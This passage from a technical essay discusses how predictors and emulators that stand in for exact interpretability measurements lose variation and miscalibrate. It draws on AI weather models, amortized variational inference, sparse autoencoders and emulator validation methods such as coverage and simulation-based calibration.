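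*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined Huawei's Pangu-Weather model using six months of forecasts and several individual storms. From three to ten days ahead, Pangu-Weather had slightly lower average errors than the main forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF. But its forecasts lost energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km, even though its grid spacing is a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km. In a forecast more than five days ahead, it weakened Typhoon Doksuri to a shallow low with a central pressure of 986 hPa. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast 957 hPa, and the actual pressure was 944 hPa. Over a few days in September 2023, the vertical winds implied by Pangu-Weather's forecasts were about 40% weaker than those in a physics-based model with the same nominal resolution.

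Averaging does not explain all of the missing detail. When Bonavita averaged ECMWF's set of alternative forecasts, the result kept nearly all its fine detail for the first 24 hours, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its own. Still, the loss function seems to be the main cause. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a comparison of ten AI weather models, attributes the missing detail overwhelmingly to the loss function rather than the architecture.

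*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the missing extremes in forecasts for 2022. It tests forecasts made one to ten days ahead, on places and months that broke their 1979–2017 records. The table gives the number of records each model forecast as a percentage of the number that occurred. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based model.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
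|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 37% | 10% | 18% |
| GraphCast | 60% | 48% | 27% |
| Aurora | 38% | 45% | 15% |
| HRES | 152% | 95% | 99% |

The few extremes that a smoothed model predicts may also be wrong. Pangu-Weather forecast fewer than a fifth as many wind records as occurred, and 76% of those it forecast did not happen. Of the wind records that Microsoft's Aurora model forecast, 36% did not happen.

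However, the forecasts still contained most of the information about extremes. When Biegert and colleagues rescaled each model's forecasts to fit the observations, while keeping the forecasts in the same order, the AI models and HRES were about equally informative. The predictions for the two heads also contain most of the information about extremes, and ranking them finds many more large effects than using a cut-off at 3.

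### Predicting a range of answers

One remedy is to change the training loss. Subich and colleagues separated the penalty for misplaced features from the penalty for features of the wrong strength, so that a model can no longer lower its loss by weakening features whose location it can't predict. Retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 GPU-days and reduced the scale of the finest features it represents realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km.

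Another option is to train a model to produce several plausible answers instead of their average. For the two heads, such a model would output *x* plus separate random noise for each head. These samples would have a variance of 2, a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7% of values above 3, as the actual effects do. But a single sample predicts any one case less accurately than the average does, with a mean squared error of 2 instead of 1. Samples above 3 average 3.5, but the actual effects in those cases average only 1.75. Samples are suitable for questions about the whole population, such as how common large effects are, while the average is better for estimating one effect.

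The draws for different components also have to come from the right joint distribution. If *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> were related, drawing them independently would reproduce the spread of each head's effects but understate the correlation between the two heads' effects.

Training weather models to produce a realistic range of forecasts has largely solved the problem of extremes, at least for heat. In *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a version of ECMWF's AI model trained this way showed no visible blurring even after ten days, while a version trained on squared error lost fine detail as the forecast went further ahead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer models of the first type on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every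 forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the two AI models. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's forecasts implied almost exactly the right number of records (the ratio of actual to forecast records was about 0.97).

A model can produce a realistic amount of variation without reproducing the physics of how it develops. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four such models from a single starting date. Three of them, which use no physical equations, had about the right amount of wind energy at small scales. In the physics-based model, this energy decreased over the following days as some of it passed to larger scales. None of the three reproduced the decrease, and in two of them the energy built up instead.

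### Similar skill, opposite answers about predictability

A predictor can be accurate enough for everyday use and still give the wrong answer to a scientific question. In physics-based simulations, very small errors in the starting conditions grow extremely fast. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the observations. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that an AI model handled errors of today's usual size fairly well but missed the fast growth of tiny ones. Anyone who took its forecasts at face value would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable without limit.

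Their larger follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six AI models with starting errors a thousandth of the usual size. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast did, but the growth came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rainfall, where it should begin. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor. None of this would have shown up in an accuracy score, because the AI models forecast about as well as conventional ones.

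The cause is disputed. Selz and Craig point to training data with errors far larger than the tiny ones being tested, and to a loss function that averages over those errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging is not the main cause. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere that has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables missed the fast growth of small errors. The network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced that growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

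This is good evidence that squared error alone does not remove the butterfly effect, though it comes from a much simpler system than the real atmosphere. It also means a better loss function will not restore a pattern if the training data leave out the variables that produce it. A predictor of patching effects trained only on whole layers would have the same problem predicting the effects of patching single neurons.

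### Sensitivity indices and regressions on predicted data

Engineers have long used emulators, which are fast statistical models of slow simulations, to find out which inputs matter most. A standard measure is the *Sobol index*, the share of the output's variance that one input explains:

$$S_x=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[a\mid x]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

The index of *x* is 0.5 for either head. A researcher who computes it from the predictions gets 1, because the predictions depend only on *x*. Even the predictor that correlates with the actual effects at 0.90 gives an index of 0.62.

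*Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) points out that a sensitivity index computed with an emulator measures the sensitivity of the emulator, not of the original simulation. The index therefore has sampling error, from the limited number of runs, and emulator error, from the difference between the emulator and the simulation. An emulator makes it easy to run a million cases, which nearly eliminates the sampling error but does not reduce the emulator error, so the researcher gets a very narrow interval around a wrong value. Janon, Nodet and Prieur (2011), in *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation*, construct intervals that include both errors, but their method needs a guaranteed limit on the emulator's error. Some emulators of physical equations have such a limit, but neural networks trained on interpretability measurements generally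 do not.

Some emulators also estimate their own uncertainty. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) compares indices based only on an emulator's average prediction with indices based on its full range of possible outputs. The second approach gives confidence intervals for the indices, but these are only as reliable as the emulator's uncertainty estimate.

Regression has similar problems when the outcome variable is predicted rather than measured. Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) show in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning* that treating predictions as observed data can produce extreme bias and misleading estimates of uncertainty. Their proposed correction for these regressions does not depend on which model made the predictions.

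Suppose *z*<sub>1</sub> is the rarity of a name in the prompt, and a researcher suspects that the first of the two heads matters more when the name is rare. A regression of the actual effects on rarity has a slope of 1, but a regression of the predicted effects has a slope of 0, so a researcher who relied on the predictions would wrongly conclude that rarity makes no difference.

Predictions can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. With 100 exact measurements, the estimated slope of the effect on *x* has a standard error of about 0.1, so a predictor trained on them could easily learn a slope of 0.9 instead of 1. If the researcher then predicts the effect for 10,000 new prompts and regresses the predictions on *x*, the slope is 0.9 with a standard error of zero, even though the predictions contain no more evidence about the slope than the original 100 measurements. Prediction-powered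 inference, a later method, uses exact measurements to correct both the estimate and its uncertainty.

### When the missing variation was only noise

The strongest defence of smoothing is that some of the variation it removes may be noise. Many reference measurements contain sampling noise, which a predictor can average out, as Covert and colleagues found with Shapley values. If *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> were noise, each head's true effect would be *x*. The predicted correlation of 1 would then be right, and most of the measured effects above 3 would be due to sampling noise.

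A single measurement per case can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a second run of the same procedure with new random samples can. The noise changes between runs, while the real effect stays the same. If *b* and *b′* are the two results for one case and *m* is the prediction, then

$$\text{lost signal}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(b-m)(b'-m)\bigr],\qquad \text{noise}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(b-b')^2\bigr].$$

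The two add up to the squared error against a single run. The table shows three possibilities for the heads. In all three, the predictor correlates with a single measurement at 0.71, and single measurements of the two heads correlate at 0.5.

| What *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> contain | Correlation between repeated runs | Noise | Lost signal | True correlation between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
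| Only noise | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half noise, half real effect | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Only real effect | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, running each of 200 cases twice would estimate the lost signal with a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to rule out the other two rows.

Without repeated runs, we can treat everything the predictor misses as noise only if we assume that the predictor fits correctly. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008) makes this assumption about its emulator for simulations that involve chance. For the two heads, treating all of the missed variance as noise would attribute half of the variance to chance in every row of the table.

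The second run has to redo every random step with new draws, including any sampled answers or subsets. Two components measured in the same run may also share noise, for example because KernelSHAP uses the same random subsets for every feature. Their correlation is then partly due to sampling. Comparing the first component's result from one run with the second component's result from the other avoids this.

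Activation patching on a fixed pair of prompts has no sampling noise. A second run gives the same number, so everything the predictor misses is lost signal. If the goal is to measure the average effect over many wordings of a prompt, the differences between wordings count as noise, and the second run should use a new wording.

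## Finding where the error comes from

Repeated measurements can separate noise in the reference values from real effects that a predictor misses. The missed effects can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, more labels will not help a predictor whose inputs lack the necessary information. Statisticians have a standard way to split the error in amortized inference, where a network replaces a separate optimisation for each data point and the same problem arises.

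### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

A variational autoencoder generates data, such as images, from a short list of hidden numbers called latent variables. Training it requires estimating which latent values could have produced each image. The exact answer is a probability distribution that is usually too complex to compute, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions, such as bell curves with independent dimensions, for the member *q* that fits best. The search maximises a score *ℒ*[*q*], the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability of the image, log *p(x)*. The two are equal only if *q* is the exact distribution.

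Running this search separately for every image takes many steps, so a variational autoencoder has an *encoder*, a network that outputs *q* for any image in one pass. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the resulting loss in two. If *q*\* is the best member of the family for a given image, then

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal L[q]=\bigl(\log p(x)-\mathcal L[q^*]\bigr)+\bigl(\mathcal L[q^*]-\mathcal L[q]\bigr).$$

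The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, the loss that remains even with the best distribution in the family. The second is the *amortization gap*, the extra loss from sharing one encoder among all images. Cremer and colleagues found *q*\* by optimising separately for each of 1,000 training images (100 for CIFAR-10) and estimated log *p(x)* with slow sampling methods. The table gives the gaps in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

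| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (simplified photographs) | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The two gaps were about equal on digits, but the amortization gap was larger on harder images. With the simple family, it made up 72% of the total on photographs. The encoder was inaccurate even though it had trained on all these images.

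The approximation gap may be larger in interpretability. Cremer and colleagues found that an image generator, which trains together with its encoder, learns to produce latent distributions that fit the chosen family. Giving the generator four hidden layers instead of none reduced the approximation gap on digits from 3.90 to 1.63 nats. A target model stays fixed, so it can't adapt to the form of a predictor.

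### The same split for ablation effects

Suppose a predictor gives each sentence of a text a score and predicts the result of an ablation by adding a constant to the scores of the remaining sentences. Let *ã* be a noisy measurement of the reference value *a*, and let *ĝ* be the prediction. Let *g*\* be the best prediction of the same additive form for that text, using scores fitted to that text alone. The mean squared error is then

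$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde a-\hat g)^2\bigr]=V+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-g^*)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g^*-\hat g)^2\bigr],$$

where *V* is the noise in the reference, the middle term is the approximation gap and the last term is the amortization gap. The parts add up exactly because *g*\* is a least-squares fit, so the part of *a* that it misses is uncorrelated with every additive prediction.

The film review "not bad" has a large approximation gap. The best additive fit gives the two words their Shapley values, 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", but it misses the classifier's output by 0.175 whether one word, both or neither is hidden, a squared error of 0.031. A shared predictor trained on other reviews might instead give "bad" a score of −0.25. If its average prediction is still right, this mistake adds an amortization gap of 0.010. Correcting the score would therefore remove about a quarter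 of the total error.

A researcher can measure the approximation gap by fitting a per-example surrogate, like those that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared with AT2, and testing it on new ablations of the same text. The fit needs many ablations, because with only a few, sampling error makes the approximation gap look too large and the amortization gap too small.

### Encoder or dictionary in sparse autoencoders

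Sparse autoencoders are well suited to testing this split. Each has a *dictionary* of feature directions and an encoder that estimates in one pass how active each feature is. Researchers can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a search that finds these values separately for each activation. If the results improve, the encoder was causing some of the error.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that the usual encoder, a linear layer followed by a simple nonlinear function, must have an amortization gap even when exact recovery is possible. They also simulated 16 features compressed into 8 dimensions and gave every method the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the features' activity nearly 10% better than the usual encoder, and a case-by-case search that started from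 the usual encoder's answers did best.

The encoder matters less when the dictionary itself is wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, left some combinations of concepts out of the training data and tested on those. A case-by-case search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary. It fell short when it used the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had learned, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

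Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found both problems in Llama-3.2-1B. The study compared ordinary dictionaries with dictionaries that have the same number of parameters but more features, each using only a few of the model's 2,048 dimensions. The score was the share of the language model's performance that remained when reconstructions replaced its activations. When each of these features used 30 dimensions, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.060 higher with encoders but only 0.007 higher with a case-by-case search, so the encoder caused nearly all of the difference. With 102 dimensions, the gap fell only from 0.115 to 0.082. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of the gap on larger models to the encoder, but this fits only the 30-dimension comparison. The search was also about 140 times slower, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with the encoder's 1.8 million.

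### Testing the causes of the amortization gap

A large amortization gap means that a better shared predictor is possible, but the size of the gap doesn't show how to get one. The gap can come from biased labels, too few labels, too small a predictor, missing information or unfamiliar cases.

Retraining the predictor with more labels shows whether it had too few. *CogFormer* (2026) trained one network for many related statistical models. With the same number of training simulations, its errors were within about 15% of those of networks trained for a single model, and more simulations reduced the gap. The two kinds of network gave nearly the same predictions for individual parameters, but the relationships between parameters differed detectably. Anyone studying correlations between predicted effects should therefore measure the gap on those correlations too.

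Enlarging the predictor tests whether its limited capacity causes the error. When Cremer and colleagues increased the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on training images. But a larger encoder overfitted, and on new images it did clearly worse than a model with a more flexible variational family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder to improve generalisation. The test therefore has to use new cases, and it is more informative if the researcher also trains the larger predictor on more labels.

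A new design can look better simply because it is larger. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, still in a single pass. In a small simulation, this raised the ELBO from −7.83 to about −6.40, but it also raised the number of parameters from 20 to 68. An ordinary encoder with 68 parameters reached −6.84, so size alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gain. The remaining gain is still useful, since an ordinary encoder needed about 116 parameters to match the new design.

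If neither more labels nor a larger predictor helps, the inputs may lack the necessary information. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) introduces a diagnostic that distinguishes failures of the network that summarises the data from failures of the network that makes inferences from the summary. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes a failure of the first kind, in which a network averaged the features of its data points and lost information that averages of their products would have kept. With the fuller summary, using ten times as many data points reduced the amortization gap by a factor of about 56 instead of 6. AT2 and VSTREAM also average attention weights over several tokens, so it would be sensible to test whether keeping more detail helps them.

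Unfamiliar cases may be harder than familiar ones, so a higher error on them doesn't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause. A better test is to add labelled cases of the unfamiliar kind to the training set and measure how much the error on that kind falls.

### An illustrative error budget

This example uses invented numbers. A predictor scores sentences using attention weights, then predicts what percentage of a language model's answers will be correct after a random half of the sentences are masked. Each reference measurement uses 50 sampled answers. The mean squared error against single measurements is 200, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 percentage points. After subtracting the noise of 40, the researcher makes the changes from label bias onwards one after another, keeping each one.

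| Source of error | Test | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the reference | Repeat each measurement with new answers | Noise of 40 | 40 |
| Interactions between sentences | Fit scores separately to each text | Error of 50 without noise | 50 |
| Label bias | Relabel with the reference procedure and retrain | 160 to 150 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar cases | Add labelled examples of computer code | 150 to 130 | 20 |
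| Too few labels | Double the number of labels | 130 to 115 | 30 |
| Too little capacity | Use a larger predictor | 115 to 110 | 5 |
| Missing information | Add hidden states to the inputs | 110 to 75 | 35 |
| Unexplained | | | 10 |

Two rows need explanation. Doubling the labels removed 15, but if this part of the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, another 15 remains. The row for unfamiliar cases comes from computer code, which made up a tenth of the test texts but was missing from the original training set. The error was 420 on code and 120 on other texts, an average of 150. Adding labelled code to the training set reduced the error on code to 220 and the average to 130, so we attribute 20 to unfamiliarity. Subtracting the 120 on other texts from the original average would have given 30, but part of that difference remained after training on code because code was still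 harder than other text.

In this example, adding hidden states is the most useful change, while a larger predictor alone is hardly worth training. Even a perfect shared predictor would have an error of 50, or about 7 percentage points, unless the researcher also scored pairs of sentences.

Each change's contribution depends on the order of the changes. A larger predictor might help much more after the researcher adds hidden states, because it would have more information to use. A single change can also affect both gaps. Cremer and colleagues kept an image generator fixed and trained weak encoders for it. Replacing a simple family of distributions with a flexible one reduced the approximation gap by only 1.5 nats but the amortization gap by 30, because the flexible family added trainable parameters. Training results also vary by chance, so a difference of 5 means little unless it appears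 in several training runs tested on the same cases.

### Refining the answer case by case

Instead of improving the shared network, researchers can improve its answer for each case. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, take the encoder's output as the starting point *λ*<sub>0</sub> and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the ELBO for that data point:

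$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\alpha\,\nabla_\lambda\mathcal L(\lambda_k).$$

Here *λ* describes the distribution *q*, and *α* is the step size. In a simulation with a known generator, the best possible average loss was about 19.63. The encoder alone gave 21.77, and 20 steps from a random start gave 22.33. Taking 20 steps from the output of an encoder trained for refinement gave 20.13, which removed about three quarters of the excess loss of the encoder alone.

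Each refinement step requires another gradient through the generator. Training takes even more compute because Kim and colleagues also differentiate through the refinement steps, which requires a Hessian-vector product for each one. Using more steps after training than during it did not improve the results further.

Part of the benefit would not carry over to a fixed target model. On a collection of questions and answers from Yahoo, an ordinary variational autoencoder had a perplexity of 62.7 (lower is better). After training, replacing its encoder with a 40-step search from a random start reduced this only to 62.3. Training with refinement reduced it to 60.4, largely because the generator improved.

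Refining estimates after training can still be worthwhile. *ELPAC* (2026) keeps its trained model fixed and optimises the estimates for each patient separately. Fifty optimisation steps improved the estimates of how far a patient's condition had progressed, while subtype assignments stayed stable. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) extends the idea to datasets too large to process at once by refining the answer one small batch at a time.

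A better score on the objective doesn't guarantee a more useful answer. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews sparse autoencoders that refine their features step by step. On Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary sparse autoencoders, but they did worse on probing tests and took much longer to train.

### Measurements with no objective to improve

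In variational inference, researchers can compute the ELBO for any new image and any proposed *q* without knowing the right answer, which isn't possible for many interpretability measurements. They can therefore refine the proposed *q*, and the amortization gap for that image was at least as large as the resulting improvement in the ELBO.

If a predictor estimates a patching effect of 0.3, no such score shows whether 0.3 is too high. Running the patch would show this, but it also gives the exact effect, so there is no longer an estimate to refine. An error budget for patching effects therefore applies only to the kinds of cases on which someone has run exact patches. If the amortization gap grows on a new kind of prompt, the predictor's output alone won't show it.

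Some interpretability measurements do have an objective for each case. Covert and colleagues distinguish quantities defined as averages over many runs from quantities that solve an optimisation problem. Shapley values fit both descriptions, so a researcher could start from predicted values and improve them by optimising KernelSHAP's least-squares objective. Unlike the ELBO, this objective requires new runs of the target model on subsets of the input.

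For a quantity that is only an average, a researcher can combine the prediction with a small new measurement. If the prediction has a mean squared error of *E* and the measurement is unbiased with an independent noise variance of *V*, the best weight for the measurement is

$$w=\frac{E}{E+V},$$

and the combined error is *EV*/(*E* + *V*). In the illustrative budget, the original predictor has an error of 160. A new measurement with only five sampled answers has a noise of 400, so it gets a weight of 0.29, and the combined error is 114. With 50 answers, the noise is 40 and the combined error is 32, so the prediction adds little to a measurement that is already fairly accurate. These weights are right only on average. On unfamiliar texts, where the predictor's error is larger than 160, the measurement should count for more.

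## Validating the predictor before relying on it

Before relying on a predictor for new cases, a researcher has to use a limited number of exact measurements to check how far to trust its predictions and any uncertainty estimates that come with them. Engineers have had the same problem for decades with emulators of slow physical simulations, and their tests can be used in interpretability with some changes.

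### Tests for emulators of physical simulations

Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, described how to fit an efficient predictor to the output of computationally intensive code. They treated the output as if a random process had produced it, although such code gives the same answer every time. This let them estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

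In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) allowed for errors in the simulation itself, which they estimated from physical observations such as data from a radiation release at Tomsk. Validating an emulator or a learned predictor tests only whether it matches the simulation or the reference measurement.

A Gaussian process emulator predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the simulation's output, with less uncertainty near the inputs it was trained on. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, describe a series of tests for validating these emulators. An emulator reproduces its training runs exactly, so only new runs of the simulation can test it. The new runs have to cover the full range of inputs for which the emulator will be used.

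The simplest test divides each error by the emulator's own standard deviation:

$$e_i=\frac{y_i-m_i}{s_i}.$$

If the emulator predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and the simulation gives 15, the standardised error is 2.5. Standardised errors above 2 or below −2 should be uncommon, and their pattern suggests what is wrong with the emulator.

| Pattern of standardised errors | Likely cause |
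|---|---|
| One isolated large error | Unusual behaviour near that input, which a few more runs nearby can confirm |
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The wrong overall trend in that region |
| Large errors close to training runs | An output that changes less smoothly than the emulator assumes |
| Many large errors without a pattern | Standard deviations that are too small |
| Errors nearly all close to 0 | Standard deviations that are too large |

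A related test is to count how many new runs fall inside the emulator's 95% intervals. Too few suggests overconfidence, while 100% in a large sample suggests that the intervals are too wide.

Most learned predictors in interpretability don't output a standard deviation with each prediction, but researchers can still estimate the typical error from one set of exact measurements and use it to standardise the errors in another. Plotting the errors against prompt length, layer or predicted effect can also show where the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

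### Errors that occur together

An emulator can pass both tests and still be wrong. Bastos and O'Hagan trained one on 20 runs of an artificial function with two inputs and tested it on 25 more. Twenty-three of those 25 results fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals, and the squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25.

These tests treat the errors as independent, but an emulator of a smooth function expects neighbouring inputs to have similar errors. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

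$$M=(y-m)^{\top}V^{-1}(y-m),$$

where *V* contains the variances and covariances that the emulator assigns to the errors. If these are right, *M* averages the number of test runs. Here it was 70.4 instead of 25, with a standard deviation of only 12.4.

Suppose the emulator predicts a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of two predictions. The expected value of *M* is 2. Standardised errors of +1 and +1 give an *M* of 1.05, while +1 and −1 give 20. Neither error is large by itself, but an *M* of 20 or more would occur only about once in 22,000 pairs if the emulator were right.

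This happened because the function changed faster with its first input than the emulator assumed, mostly where that input was small. Bastos and O'Hagan added the 25 test runs and five others to the training data and tested the new emulator on 30 further runs. *M* was 51.1 with an expected value of 30, which is much better but still high.

Their second example was a simulation of how a plant canopy reflects light. Only 80 of 100 test runs fell inside their 95% intervals, and *M* was 750 instead of the expected 100. They used plots to trace much of the problem to one input. When that input was above 700, the output shifted and became more variable. They changed the form of the emulator, moved 50 of the test runs into the training data and tested on the other 50. This time 94% fell inside their intervals, and *M* was 63.9 instead of the expected 50. The second test is weaker than it appears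 because they had used all 100 runs to decide what to change, but they had no access to the simulation to make new ones.

mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a validation guide in the documentation of an emulation package, therefore asks for new test runs after every rebuild. It treats a result in the outer 5% of either tail of the expected distribution as a sign of failure, and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence. Some failures are harmless, however. An emulator with a lot of training data may have tiny errors and even tinier standard deviations, so it fails the tests although it is accurate enough for the job.

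A predictor's errors are likely to be correlated within a prompt. Suppose its errors for 100 attention heads each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt. The error in the average effect over the heads then has a standard deviation of about 0.55, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. A researcher who compares average effects between prompts could therefore reach badly wrong conclusions even if the predictor's individual errors look acceptable.

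### Coverage and simulation-based calibration

A test of a method's intervals measures their *coverage*, the share of cases in which the interval contains the reference value. For 90% intervals, coverage should be 90%. A single case can't test this, because a correct method's interval will sometimes miss the reference value, and an interval that is far too wide will nearly always contain it.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more informative test for methods that estimate an unknown quantity from data. A computer draws a true value from the range considered plausible beforehand (the *prior*) and simulates data from that value. The method then produces samples that represent its uncertainty about the true value. The rank of the true value is the number of samples below it. Over many simulations,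 every rank should be equally common.

The same test works for a learned predictor that outputs several plausible values per case, with the reference measurement in place of the true value. Suppose the predictor outputs nine values for the effect of patching a head. If the measured effect is higher than seven of them, its rank is 7. The table shows idealised results for ten cases. The last column counts how many of the ten measured effects fall between the lowest and highest of their nine predicted values. This count should average eight.

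| Predicted values | Ranks of the ten measured effects | Inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Too close together | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2 |
| Too spread out | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 10 |
| Too low | 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 6 |

Coverage alone would reveal only the problem in the second row, because a well-calibrated predictor has all ten effects inside the range 11% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time. The ranks are clearer evidence. With a well-calibrated predictor, all ten ranks fall between 3 and 6 about once in 10,000 times, and all are 4 or higher 0.6% of the time.

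Ten cases can reveal only large faults in a predictor. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets in most of their examples, which is practical when the simulation supplies the true values. In interpretability, each case requires an exact measurement. Noise in the reference measurements can also make a good predictor look overconfident. If that noise is as large as the predictor's uncertainty, correct 90% intervals for the true effect will contain only about 76% of the measurements.

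The test applies to one quantity at a time. A predictor can be well calibrated for each of two heads but badly calibrated for the difference between them, so a researcher who plans to study differences should rank those too. These methods measure miscalibration but do not correct it (*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, 2022).

Even a mathematical error bound needs checking if one of its terms is an estimate. Zhang and Wang derived a bound on the error of their Hessian correction, but had to estimate one of its terms from three points along each patch. The bound held for 95% of component-prompt pairs in Gemma-2-2B, but only 82% in GPT-2.

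### Overconfidence in amortized inference

The largest test of coverage for amortized methods comes from simulation-based inference, which uses an observation to estimate a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the parameters of a scientific simulation. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms on seven problems, including an epidemic, a particle collision and the merger of two black holes.

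Two of the algorithms are amortized. Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output the posterior for any observation, and neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to match parameters to observations. The other five must be rerun for each observation. Three of these are sequential neural methods, which concentrate their simulations on parameters that could explain the observation. The other two, rejection ABC and SMC-ABC, keep parameters whose simulated output resembles the observation.

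Hermans and colleagues trained each algorithm on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. They tested the amortized algorithms on at least 5,000 new cases and the others on 300. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the true parameters less often than they should have. Training on fewer simulations tended to make this worse, but training on many did not guarantee good coverage.

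The amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than the others. They are also easier to test, because one trained network can process thousands of new cases. Testing an amortized method on the common problems took about 200 CPU days, compared with 2,800 for a method that starts over for each case. Testing an amortized method also evaluates the network people will use, while testing the other kind evaluates only the general procedure.

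Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently improved coverage, although the average could still be overconfident. A user can also relabel a network's regions to match their measured coverage, for example by reporting 97% regions as 90% regions if they contain the true value 90% of the time.

Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence much worse than excessive caution, because it can lead scientists to rule out the true value. Ordinary accuracy measures may not distinguish the two. In one of their examples, an overconfident posterior and a cautious one were equally easy to tell apart from the correct posterior (AUROC 0.7 for both). In interpretability, excessive caution also wastes effort, because researchers make exact measurements for cases the predictor had already got right.

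Correct coverage doesn't show that a method is useful. A method that ignores the observation and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. A predictor that gives the same wide interval for every attention head could also have perfect coverage, so researchers should also report interval widths.

### Good average coverage and a bad subgroup

Suppose a predictor gives 90% intervals for 1,000 cases, 900 from factual prompts and 100 from code. The intervals contain the reference value in 846 of the factual cases (94%) and 54 of the code cases (54%). Overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the predictor is badly overconfident about code. Widening all the intervals until they contain the reference value in 90% of the code cases would make the intervals for factual prompts far too wide.

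Coverage describes average performance. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that even exact Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single parameter value. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a method works given the data a scientist actually has, rather than over the whole prior. One of its three case studies uses amortized inference for a neuroscience model. The equivalent in interpretability is to test a predictor on cases like those it will be used to analyse.

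### Naming the use and drawing the check sample

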